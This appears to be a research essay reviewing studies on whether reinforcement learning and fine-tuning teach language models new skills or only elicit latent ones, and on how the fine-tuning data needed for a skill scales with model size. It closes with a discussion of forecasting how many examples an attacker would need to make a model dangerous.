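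The results on individual puzzles are more informative than the totals. On hard graph-colouring problems, the ProRL model succeeded on 96% of single attempts, compared with 12% for the distilled model, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, including a different set of graph-colouring problems, the ProRL model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested. A program generates new puzzles for each of these tasks, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain either result. Prolonged training apparently enabled the model to solve new problems on a few tasks, while on most it let the model solve problems it could already solve in far fewer attempts.

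The AIME results at these budgets are much weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues report that the distilled model solved 93.3% of the 2024 problems within 8,192 attempts and the first ProRL model solved 83.3%. A program guessing at random would be expected to solve over 99.9%. Neither model guesses uniformly, so this doesn't mean that their solutions were guesses, but a correct final answer alone is almost no evidence of reasoning when a model has that many attempts.

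Wu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, using the same 7-billion-parameter base model and the same collection of problems. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, reinforcement learning scored 40.8% and supervised fine-tuning 36.0%. With 256 attempts, supervised fine-tuning scored 66.9%, the base model 63.2%, and reinforcement learning 55.2%. The loss of rare solutions was therefore not an inevitable result of training on those problems.

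### Composing functions that the model knows

Yuan and colleagues invented a task to avoid both contamination and uncertainty about which skills the model already had. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters, for example by reordering or filtering its characters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. To teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the functions, they had it solve problems with the definitions in the prompt, then fine-tuned it on its correct solutions with the definitions removed. The model could then apply a function given only its name.

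In the second stage, the researchers trained copies of this model further with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. For the supervised version, they repeatedly collected the model's own correct solutions and trained it on them. The training problems used either one function or two nested functions, as in func_2(func_16(x)). The test problems combined functions that the researchers had left out of the second stage, so the model could not have memorised the combinations.

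| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% | near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27–30% | about 15% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% | – |

The first row is striking because this model applied single functions correctly about 90% of the time, so applying them one after another should have solved about 73% of the three-function problems. It could apply each function but did not chain them, and training on pairs got it to chain three or four. It still fell short of a general procedure, which, given its 64% success rate on pairs (80% per function), would have solved 51% of problems with three functions and 41% with four.

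The improvement also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic Countdown skills, but had practised combining only string functions, solved 35% of unseen three-step Countdown problems. It had evidently learned something about combining steps that did not depend on string functions. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown itself and found that they could handle more numbers and solution structures absent from training, though some unbalanced structures remained difficult.

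Training on separate skills does not seem to be enough to teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored more than 69% on each of two mathematical skills after reinforcement learning but usually failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that training on individual skills may not improve performance on combined tasks, although training on combined tasks improves the individual skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of existing mathematics problems, chained so that the second needed the answer to the first. This raised accuracy on chains of three from 40 to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58 to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model. Those models could already solve many of the chains, so the gain is mostly in reliability.

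Yuan and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning was essential, because supervised fine-tuning on the same pairs did so badly. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this holds in general. It used problems that chained four string functions. Reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% after 80 million tokens. Supervised fine-tuning on combined problems brought the model to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with the two stages using 40 million tokens in total. Supervised training can therefore teach a model to combine functions, and here it produced the initial successes that reinforcement learning needed.

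### When the model never tries the right method

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found a case where reinforcement learning did not give a model a method it lacked. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and problems in arithmetic modulo 11, with symbols in place of the digits and the key in the prompt. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations and asked for the result, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. They fine-tuned the model to work forwards through the operations, backwards from the end, or by either method at random, then applied reinforcement learning on longer problems.

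All three versions scored about 80% on short problems before reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, accuracy on longer problems levelled off at about 60% for the model with only the forward method and about 50% for the model with only the backward method. The model with both methods reached at least 95% because it learned to use the forward method when asked for the result and the backward method when asked for the start. Reinforcement learning selected between existing methods very effectively and made them more accurate on long problems, but the researchers never saw it produce a new method.

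This is compatible with Yuan and colleagues' result. Their model presumably solved some pairs of functions from the start, so training had successes to reinforce. A model that always works forwards never produces a backward solution, so training has none to reinforce. In both cases, learning depends on whether the model's own attempts include a useful example, and a model that succeeds with probability p needs an average of 1/p attempts to produce one.

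### Supplying the first successes

Cai and colleagues tried to expand what models could solve by training them on examples at the edge of their ability. In each of three rounds, they had a model attempt every training problem 256 times. They chose 10 problems that it solved only after many attempts and 10 that it had just failed to solve, and fine-tuned it on a stronger model's worked solutions to these 20 problems. Then they trained it with GRPO on a range of problems that it solved often enough to learn from.

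Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised the average pass@256 on three mathematics tests by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The starting models failed on 538 problems, counting a problem once for each model that missed it. The trained models, also given 256 attempts, solved 226 of these, though the starting models would have solved some of the 226 if they had tried again. The total number unsolved fell from 538 to 350, a net gain of 188.

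These figures may be unreliable even after that correction. For one model, Cai and colleagues count 86 unsolved problems, but their test scores imply 53. Their starting scores are also surprisingly low. Qwen3-8B solved 20% of MATH-500 in one attempt in their tests, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 76% for Qwen3-8B-Base. Something in the set-up, such as the prompt or a limit on answer length, may have kept the models from showing skills they had. If so, some of the 226 would be cases of elicitation.

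Even if the gains are real, reinforcement learning did not achieve them alone. The stronger model supplied up to 60 worked solutions, which Li and Liu would count as outside information. Still, the experiment suggests that a little outside help may be enough to make a problem reachable. A demonstration that raises p from one in a million to one in a hundred cuts the average number of attempts needed for a success from a million to 100, and reinforcement learning can then raise p further.

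### Why combinations are the contested case

Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining existing abilities. By that definition, a model that goes from almost never chaining three functions to doing so 30% of the time has learned a new skill. Krishnamurthy and colleagues classify chaining as refinement, because they treat it as an instance of improving an existing strategy. The two teams could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds skills.

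If combinations of existing skills never count as new skills, the claim that reinforcement learning adds no skills is true almost by definition. A proof consists of inferences that mathematicians already know how to make, and a program consists of familiar commands, so by this standard hardly any achievement in mathematics or programming involves a new skill. But if every new combination counts, almost any correct answer to an unfamiliar question would be a new skill.

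Whether training added a skill depends on why the model could not combine the functions before. It may only have lacked the habit of writing down each intermediate result. If so, the skill was latent, and telling the model to work from the innermost function outwards should raise its score without any training. If the model still fails with such instructions because it loses track of which function comes next, training has added something that prompting could not. Yuan and colleagues report that after reinforcement learning, errors from ignoring or misunderstanding the nesting fell substantially, and most of the remaining failures came from misapplying single functions. This is good evidence that the way the model handles combinations changed, but it fits either explanation.

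An average success rate of 5% on three-function problems before training could mean that the model solved each problem one time in 20, so 100 attempts would nearly always produce a correct answer. But Yuan and colleagues found difficult combinations where the starting model's pass@k was near zero and reinforcement learning raised it substantially. That change is hard to describe as making existing successes more frequent.

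### Small models and short runs

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and many of the training runs lasted only a few hundred steps, so the results do not establish a limit for frontier systems. A larger base model may occasionally solve problems that a small one never does, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to reinforce. Longer training on increasingly difficult problems can also lead a model to succeed where it did not at the start, as in the ten-step example, where the number of attempts needed fell from 170,000 to 35.

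Reinforcement learning is not inherently limited to what a pretrained model can do. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without examples of human play. Yue and colleagues suggest that language models differ because they have vastly more possible responses than Go has moves, so training has to rely on the base model to propose sensible ones. They call this reliance a "double-edged sword" because it makes learning possible but keeps the model close to what it already does. They leave open whether much more training would overcome this, and propose better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment, where a model can run its code, see what fails and try again. This feedback gives the model information that was in neither its pretraining data nor its first attempt.

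## How does the cost of acquiring a skill change as models grow?

Larger models usually need less fine-tuning data than smaller ones to reach the same performance, sometimes far less. Researchers have been fitting formulas to this trend since at least 2021, but the estimated reduction in data differs by orders of magnitude between tasks and training methods. Most of the formulas describe loss, which tends to fall smoothly. A model's score on a task may stay near chance until the model is capable enough or has enough examples, so the amount of data needed to acquire a skill is much harder to extrapolate than the loss.

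### How much data pretraining replaces

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much fine-tuning data pretraining can replace. They trained models of many sizes on Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on English text. They then estimated how much more Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to match the pretrained one. When Python data was scarce, this "effective data transferred", D_T, followed

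D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters. With text pretraining, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. In one example, pretraining was worth about 1,000 times as much Python as the 300,000 characters used to fine-tune a 40-million-parameter model.

Because β is about twice α, making the model ten times larger was worth about as much as a hundredfold increase in fine-tuning data. The fine-tuning data needed to keep D_T constant therefore falls roughly as 1/N². This is close to the trend forecasters want, although keeping D_T constant is not quite the same as keeping performance constant. The two should be nearly the same when data is scarce, because models trained from scratch on scarce data stopped improving with size.

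This rate depends heavily on the pretraining data. When half of that data was code in other programming languages, β stayed at 0.38 but α fell to 0.096. The same calculation then implies that a model ten times larger needs about 1/9,000 as much fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues take a small α as a sign that the pretraining data is close to the target. In that case extra Python adds little, so it takes a huge amount to make up for a smaller model.

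Stray Python in the English text could have produced some of the apparent transfer. To check, the researchers added Python equal to 0.3% of the text, about as much as would explain their larger models' performance before fine-tuning. If stray code explained the transfer, this addition should have doubled the effective data. The effective data instead rose 4.5-fold, so most of the benefit came from the text itself.

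The formula did not hold when Python data was plentiful. Small pretrained models then did worse than models trained from scratch, an effect the researchers call ossification. They tested transfer only to Python, and only by further training on raw code. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) later modelled test loss directly, as a function of pretraining steps and fine-tuning examples.

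### Loss, model size and number of examples

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, studied translation and summarisation with models of 1 to 16 billion parameters. They fitted the formula

L = A / (X^α · D^β) + E

Here L is the fine-tuned model's test perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the correct output), D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and X is another quantity, such as model size. E is a floor that L approaches as X and D increase.

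For a fixed L, the number of examples needed is proportional to X^(−α/β). The last column of the table applies this to the exponents that Zhang and colleagues fitted for model size.

| Task | Method | α | β | Reduction in examples needed when model size doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | All weights | 0.52 | 0.15 | 11-fold |
| English–German translation | LoRA | 0.36 | 0.081 | 22-fold |
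| English–Chinese translation | All weights | 0.34 | 0.14 | 5-fold |
| English–Chinese translation | LoRA | 0.31 | 0.025 | 5,400-fold |
| Summarisation | All weights | 0.24 | 0.087 | 7-fold |
| Summarisation | LoRA | 0.11 | 0.03 | 13-fold |

The 5,400-fold reduction is too unreliable to use for forecasting. Extra examples hardly improved the model in that case, so β is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies any error. If β were 0.03 instead of 0.025, the reduction would be about 1,300-fold. A large drop in the fine-tuning data needed may therefore mean only that the data has little effect on the loss.

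The formula also extrapolated poorly to the 16-billion-parameter models, especially for LoRA and soft prompts on English–Chinese translation. The researchers had fitted it to only four smaller sizes, and pretraining of the largest English–Chinese model had been unstable.

Longer pretraining reduced the number of fine-tuning examples needed, but by less than a larger model did. When all the weights are trained, the exponents imply that doubling the pretraining data cuts the number by a factor of 2.3 to 2.6, while doubling the model size cuts it by a factor of 5 to 11. This comparison is rough because the researchers used checkpoints (saved copies) from partway through pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model instead of training a new model on each amount of data.

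O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested newer models on four datasets from commercial customers. Loss fell steadily with model size in their first experiments, but they had too few sizes to fit a law. They then fixed the training settings and fitted a curve to six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters:

L(N) = L∞ + A · N^(−α)

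L∞ is the loss that the curve approaches for very large models. The exponent α was between 0.31 and 0.40 for LoRA and between 0.40 and 0.51 for training all the weights. These estimates are uncertain. For one dataset, choosing the best learning rate for each model lowered the exponent from 0.51 to 0.33.

Estimating how the number of examples needed to acquire a skill changes as models grow requires a law that combines model size with the number of examples. O'Neill and colleagues did not have enough data to fit one, but they compared 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 examples on models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Tripling the examples cut the loss by about 20% on a leasing dataset and 8% on a security dataset, regardless of model size.

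These percentages show why the same improvement in a model can save different amounts of data. Suppose that loss follows a power law and that a larger model starts with 8% lower loss on both datasets. To match it, a smaller model would need three times as many examples on the security data, but only about 1.5 times as many on the leasing data, where examples help more.

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parameters are active for each token, so it is also unclear whether to measure their size by active or total parameters. The three such models that O'Neill and colleagues tested fitted the trend best at the geometric mean of the two. By that rule, a model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, counts as having about 72 billion, and a forecast based on the total would underestimate the cost.

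### When a skill first appears

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied task scores instead of loss. They wanted to predict when a skill would appear in future models, using only models that still scored near chance. They described a model's performance as

performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is now the model's pretraining loss and B is roughly the score from guessing. Performance stays at B until the loss falls below E, the emergence point, and then rises in a straight line with slope A.

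The researchers used pretraining loss because models of different sizes with the same loss performed similarly, even after fine-tuning. They could therefore treat checkpoints of one model as a series of weaker and stronger models. They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

Fine-tuning on a task moved its emergence point to weaker models, and more data moved it further. The researchers found that the shift followed what they call an emergence law:

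E(D) = k · log(D)^α + C

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants fitted to each task. To predict when the skill would appear without fine-tuning, they set D to the number of examples in a few-shot prompt, which shows the model a few solved problems before the question.

They fitted the law to 3-billion-parameter checkpoints that had been fine-tuned on different fractions of the training data, and kept the larger models for testing. On all four tasks, the predicted emergence point was within 0.1 nats (about 0.14 bits of information) of the true one. They then removed the stronger checkpoints from the fit to see how far ahead they could predict emergence. The table compares the training compute of the weakest model past the emergence point with that of the strongest model in the earliest successful fit.

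| Task | What it tests | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 3.9 |
| CoLA | Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 |

A fourfold lead is useful but short. Snell and colleagues contrast it with OpenAI's thousandfold lead in forecasting skills that had already emerged. The GSM8K results were also somewhat erratic, as one forecast just missed the 0.1-nat threshold while the forecasts on either side met it.

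They also compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training data. The law correctly predicted that the second version would emerge first on MMLU. This supports the method but also means a fit to one series may not apply to models trained on different data.

Their most ambitious forecast used the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA 2 on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Without fine-tuning, each model solved less than 0.2% of the problems. Using the fitted law, they placed the emergence point about 0.15 nats beyond the largest model, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this forecast without a much larger model trained on the same data.

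If 0.15 nats separates 70 billion parameters from 325 billion, as in the APPS forecast, then 0.1 nats corresponds to nearly a threefold difference in model size. A forecast could therefore be off by nearly a factor of three in model size and still count as successful.

### From the emergence point to the number of examples

The emergence law can also be turned around to estimate how much fine-tuning data a model needs. Setting E(D) equal to the model's pretraining loss L and solving for D gives

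D = exp(((L − C)/k)^(1/α))

Snell and colleagues did not include this inversion in their paper, and their tests do not cover it directly. The inversion gives the number of examples at which performance first rises above chance, so reaching a useful score takes more examples. The table uses made-up values of k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.7. The last column also assumes that performance rises by 10 percentage points for every 0.05 nats past the emergence point.

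| Pretraining loss | Examples needed to reach the emergence point | Examples needed to score 10 points above chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 403 | 1,097 |
| 1.9 | 55 | 148 |
| 1.8 | 7 | 20 |

Each 0.1-nat drop in pretraining loss divides the number of examples needed by about 7.4. An error of 0.1 nats in the estimated emergence point would therefore change the estimated number of examples by the same factor, so a method can predict accurately when a skill appears and still give a poor estimate of how many examples it takes.

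The estimate also depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose a researcher has measured only the models at 2.0 and 1.9 nats, which need 403 and 55 examples. Curves with α equal to 0.5, 1 or 2 can all pass through both points if k and C are adjusted. For the next model, at 1.8 nats, the curve with α = 0.5 gives 11 examples and the one with α = 1 gives 7. With α = 2, the model is already past the emergence point and needs no fine-tuning. Measurements at several losses and training set sizes would narrow the range of possible curves, but the estimate is always most sensitive to the curve's shape where the researcher has no data.

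Snell and colleagues found that small training sets were often important for accurate predictions. This is a problem for the inversion because the smallest sets that still produced emergence in their checkpoints often had a few hundred examples. An estimate of seven examples would depend on the part of the curve between those sets and the few-shot prompt, where they had no fine-tuning results.

### Later forecasts from weak models

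Later researchers seem to have tried other methods of predicting emergence more often than they have retested the emergence law. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* lists fine-tuning as one of several methods, alongside those based on pretraining loss.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave weak models hints instead of fine-tuning them. A hint might be the opening part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden. Another method mixes a stronger model's next-token scores with the weak model's own. More help raised accuracy smoothly, even in models that scored near zero without it. The researchers then fitted one curve to accuracy as a function of both model scale and amount of help, and set the help to zero to forecast how a larger model would do alone.

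On GSM8K, they fitted this curve to models trained with at most 10^20 operations and forecast the accuracy of one trained with 10^23. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true accuracy, 25.9%, while an ordinary scaling law was 13 points too low. They extrapolated across a thousandfold increase in compute, much further than Snell and colleagues managed, but relied on a stronger model that could see the solutions. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

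These results support the broader idea behind the emergence law, that help and scale can partly substitute for each other in a regular way. For most of the curves, a given increase in the hint could replace about the same proportional increase in scale at every level of accuracy. But van Adrichem and colleagues forecast performance without fine-tuning, so their method doesn't show how many training examples a model would need. A hint can also contain most of the answer, like Greenblatt and colleagues' dictionary prompt.

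*Before They Can Solve* (2026) studies software agents, a setting where base models often fail because they cannot format a command correctly. It uses successful runs by fine-tuned agents to test how well a base model could perform after fine-tuning. Across ten pairs of base and fine-tuned models, the base models' ranking on these tests closely matched their fine-tuned versions' ranking on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks. The tests can help a developer choose which model to train, but they don't measure how much training it will need.

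### Models that fail to improve

Even when loss changes smoothly with model size, the gains from fine-tuning can differ sharply. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions written by DeepSeek's R1 was enough to recover substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, even though their loss on held-out solutions improved.

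The large model also improved substantially with the smallest possible LoRA adapter, which had only 0.03% as many trainable parameters, so its advantage did not come only from having more parameters to train. The paper suggests that reasoning may already be partly latent in larger models.

A gradual fall in the number of examples needed can look like a sharp divide when researchers test only one size of training set, so the contrast does not necessarily mean that the number drops suddenly at some model size. With the made-up values used earlier, 29 examples would move the emergence point to a loss of about 1.87 nats. A model at 1.8 nats needs 7 examples and would improve, while models at 1.9 and 2.0 nats need 55 and 403 and would not. The emergence law doesn't explain why some models got worse, though, because under it performance never falls below its starting level.

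Failures like these are difficult to include in a fitted trend. In this experiment, the 32-billion-parameter model needed at most 29 solutions for a substantial gain, but 29 were not enough for the smaller models. They might need 50 solutions or 50,000, or no number of such solutions might work.

Suppose that four models, each about three times the size of the last, would need 8,000, 2,000, 500 and 125 examples to learn a skill, a fourfold drop at each step. A researcher with only 1,000 examples will see the two smaller models fail. If the researcher records 1,000 as the number each of those two models needs, the best-fitting line falls only twofold at each step. For a model ten times larger than the biggest one tested, that line predicts about 44 examples, while the true trend gives 8.

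Leaving out the failures is not much better. It discards half the evidence in this example, and when results are noisy, the small models that remain will tend to be the ones that did unusually well. It is better to record each failure as "more than 1,000" and fit the trend with methods designed for such incomplete measurements, as medical researchers do for patients who outlive a study. Even these methods usually assume that every model would eventually succeed.

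Small models' responses to fine-tuning depend on their earlier training as well as their size. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026) used LoRA to apply a small amount of reinforcement learning to several small models. With a large adapter, general instruction-tuned models improved significantly on mathematics, and so did DeepScaleR, which had already been through reinforcement learning. But performance collapsed in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a specialised mathematics model, and in Qwen3-0.6B. A trend across model sizes that mixes such models will partly reflect their earlier training.

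Poor training settings can distort the trend in the opposite direction. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that small models are much more sensitive than large ones to settings such as the learning rate. When they pretrained models with 4 to 34 million parameters, they could not fit a reliable scaling law by trying 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, and needed 256 for an accurate one. If fine-tuning behaves the same way, researchers who try the same small number of combinations at every size will overestimate the cost for small models and make the trend look too steep.

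Poorly chosen settings may be less of a problem for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues tested models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that a single LoRA learning rate worked almost as well as each model's best one. But Lourie and colleagues warn that extrapolation compounds small errors even when the settings are good, and they cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

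### Predicting data needs from 32 examples

Researchers would have less need to extrapolate from smaller models if they could estimate, with few resources, how much data the model of interest needs. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Je and Raffel, 2025) presents a method for estimating this with only 32 labelled examples of a task and no fine-tuning on it.

They began by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks, including legal, medical and financial ones, using between 50 and 5,000 examples. Scores on some tasks improved with just 50 examples, while others hardly changed until the training set was large enough, then rose sharply. A task's score before fine-tuning poorly predicted which pattern it would follow.

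The researchers summarised each task by the area under its learning curve, which plots performance against the number of examples on a logarithmic scale. Performance runs from 0, the score before fine-tuning, to 1, the human score or the model's best score, whichever was higher. An area close to 1 means that a few examples are nearly enough, and an area close to 0 means that even thousands bring little improvement.

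To predict this area, Je and Raffel have the model answer up to 2,500 unlabelled questions, then label 32 from the 10% on which it is least confident. For each of the 32, they calculate the gradient, the direction in which training on that example would change the weights. They then measure how closely each pair of gradients aligns. Learning from one example should help with the others if most gradients point in similar directions, but the task probably takes more data if they conflict.

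A simple linear formula, fitted to the other 29 tasks, converts the median alignment into a predicted area, which I = (1 − area)/area then turns into the exponent of a predicted learning curve:

performance = n^I

where n is the position on the logarithmic scale of examples, from 0 to 1. The average error in the predicted area was 8.6%. An area of 0.5, for example, means that the model gets half of its possible improvement from about 71 examples, if the scale runs from 1 to 5,000. If the area is off by 0.086 in either direction, the estimate becomes about 24 or 185. The method is therefore good enough to tell whether a task needs dozens of examples or thousands, but not to give a precise number.

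All of the main results come from one model, so they do not show how data needs change with size. A developer could in principle repeat the measurement on a series of models, including the largest, and compare the predictions directly. The developer would first have to fine-tune each model on enough other tasks to fit the linear formula. Outsiders could not do this for a model with private weights, because they cannot calculate its gradients. The scale would also have to change, because Je and Raffel measure progress from each model's own starting score, and comparing data needs across models requires the same target for every model.

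## Why does the answer change how a cost trend should be extended?

Anyone who extends a cost trend to a larger model assumes that whatever made the cost fall will keep working in the same way. The cost falls for a different reason in each of the opening section's four cases, so whether this assumption is reasonable depends on which case applies.

### What each case predicts

If the models already have the skill but don't show it, the examples only have to indicate which behaviour the tester wants. Donoway and colleagues' toy model gave a base model eight equally likely ways of responding, and one example was enough. A larger model can't improve on that unless it needs no examples at all, so the number needed is already near its minimum. Suppose models with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters need 8, 4 and 2 examples. Extending the trend to 16 billion parameters gives half an example, which is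 meaningless. As with password-locked models, the tester also can't infer much about how good the larger model will be from how few examples it needs.

If models have the component skills but rarely combine them, the cost of reinforcement learning depends on how reliable each step is. For a task with five independent steps, the average number of attempts needed for the first success is 1/s⁵, where s is the success rate of a single step. It takes about 412 attempts when s is 0.3, 32 when it is 0.5, 6 when it is 0.7 and fewer than 2 when it is 0.9. The number of attempts, and the cost with it, falls steeply and then flattens, so extending the early part of the curve predicts too large a fall. Measuring s directly gives a better forecast than extending the curve.

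The trend is different again for a skill that a model lacks but can learn quickly, such as reading a set of digits that someone invented yesterday. Pretraining on existing text can't supply the key to those digits, so the number of examples needed levels off at the few that convey the key's 22 bits, however large the model is. If someone publishes the key and it gets into the next model's training data, that number can drop to almost zero. The date when developers collected the data would predict this drop better than the model's size.

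For skills that are slow to learn, consider Donoway and colleagues' toy model of teaching again, in which each example shows one of K parts at random. Suppose that the task requires every part and that pretraining has left only m of them missing. When j missing parts have yet to appear, the next example shows one of them with probability j/K, so finding one takes K/j examples on average. The total is

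K · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

The table applies this to a task with 100 parts, assuming the model learns a part from a single example. The last column shows what would happen if every example showed a part the model lacked at the start.

| Parts the model lacks | Examples needed, any part at random | Examples needed, missing parts only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 519 | 519 |
| 50 | 450 | 225 |
| 10 | 293 | 29 |
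| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With random examples, a model that has learned 99 of the skill's 100 parts still needs 100 examples. Once pretraining supplies the last part, the number drops from 100 to however many are needed to elicit the complete skill. If the examples target the missing parts instead, the number needed falls smoothly as pretraining supplies more of them. An abrupt drop can therefore come from a poor match between the examples and what the model lacks, which a tester can't easily improve without knowing what is missing.

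### A forecast that is 50 times too high

Suppose researchers find that models with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters need 8,000, 4,000 and 2,000 examples to reach a useful score. If N is the number of parameters in billions, the trend is

examples needed = 8,000 / N

which gives 500 examples for a model with 16 billion parameters. The three measurements fit this line perfectly.

Now suppose that all three models lacked one part of the skill, and that the number of examples needed was halving because larger models learned that part faster. If the 16-billion-parameter model learns the part in pretraining, it has the whole skill, and 10 examples may be enough to bring it out. The forecast of 500 would then be 50 times too high, even though every measurement was accurate. Testing an 8-billion-parameter model might not reveal the error. If that model still lacked the part, it would need 1,000 examples,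 as the trend predicts, and the trend would look even more convincing.

The error could matter a great deal to someone assessing misuse. For an attacker who can collect only 100 examples, a model with 16 billion parameters would be enough, but the trend implies that the attacker would need one with 80 billion.

Adding one missing ingredient could plausibly cause a 50-fold drop. *Bits That Count* found that teaching a model a relevant skill beforehand cut the information it needed by a factor of 10 to 100, without changing the model's size. But the researchers taught that skill deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary pretraining has the same effect.

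A forecaster who suspects that the smaller models lack part of a capability should give both possible outcomes and their probabilities. If there is a 20% chance that the larger model will have learned the missing part, the forecast is an 80% chance of needing 500 examples and a 20% chance of needing 10. This is more useful than the average of 402, which matches neither outcome and doesn't show the 20% chance that 100 examples will be enough. Estimating that chance requires some idea of what the smaller models lack and whether the next model's training data contains it.

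### Why cheap skills don't make harder ones cheap

The opposite mistake is to assume that because some skills take very few examples, harder ones will take only slightly more. Suppose a model needs two examples to start solving grade-school problems that were already within its ability. A forecaster might guess that competition geometry will take 20. If the model lacks the methods that geometry requires, it might take 20,000, and the forecast would be 1,000 times too low. The number of examples in the first case measured only how easily the model could switch to a behaviour it already had.

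The program length needed for a higher score can rise steeply even within one task. The 4,358-bit program that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found for Olmo3-32B scored 72.2% on GSM8K. Reaching 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, or 275 times as many, and their longest programs did not improve much on that. A shorter program may exist for the higher score, but nobody could have predicted how many bits the last few points would take from the number needed for the first 70.

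Averaging over tasks can produce the same mistake. Suppose that one model needs 10 examples for each of five tasks and 10,000 for each of five others, while a larger model needs 10 for each of eight tasks and 10,000 for each of the other two. The average falls from 5,005 to 2,008, but those last two tasks still need as many examples as before. If one of them is the dangerous one, the falling average doesn't show when it will need fewer examples.

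### What a good fit leaves open

Snell and colleagues, who fitted the emergence law, don't know why fine-tuning moves the emergence point to weaker models. They ask whether fine-tuning speeds up a phase change (an abrupt reorganisation inside the model) or only brings out a latent skill. When they tried other ways of moving the emergence point, they found that updating the model's weights mattered, but they don't consider this a complete explanation.

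A good fit can't show whether fine-tuning speeds up a phase change or surfaces a latent skill, because both explanations predict the same kind of curve. In either case, a stronger checkpoint needs fewer examples, either because it is closer to the phase change or because it already has more of the skill. More examples therefore move the emergence point to weaker models under both explanations, and a formula with three adjustable constants can describe that shift.

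The successful forecasts are some evidence against a sudden change between the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints and the larger models. If pretraining had abruptly supplied a missing part in that range, the skill should have appeared earlier than predicted. But a fairly large drop in cost could still fall within the forecasts' 0.1-nat margin of error.

The cause of a cost trend matters little when estimating the cost for a model that falls between two tested ones, but it matters much more for a model far larger than any tested, or one whose developers have changed the training data. Snell and colleagues warn that their law may not carry over to models with a different architecture or training method, such as distillation. Lourie and colleagues note that pretraining loss no longer reliably predicts capability when the pretraining data changes. New data is also an obvious way for a model to gain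 a missing part of a capability, so an abrupt drop in cost is most likely in the same cases where the trend is least reliable.

### The objection that only the cost matters

A sceptic could say that if ten examples are enough to make a model dangerous, an attacker has no reason to care whether they elicited the skill or taught it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues similarly suggest judging the release of a model's weights by how much access to them shortens the program needed for an unsafe task. If access hardly shortens the program, releasing the weights does not make the task easier.

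Researchers can also make useful predictions about an existing model without explaining its behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each of a small set of queries is to produce a harmful response. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so they can forecast risks over up to a thousand times as many queries. They don't need to know why some queries are riskier, because the model stays the same.

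For a present model, the sceptic is right as long as the measured cost is close to the lowest possible cost, but often it isn't. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. With better scaffolding (the program that gives a model its tools and instructions), the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them within several. Hofstätter and colleagues point out that people have sometimes elicited latent capabilities from models long after their release.

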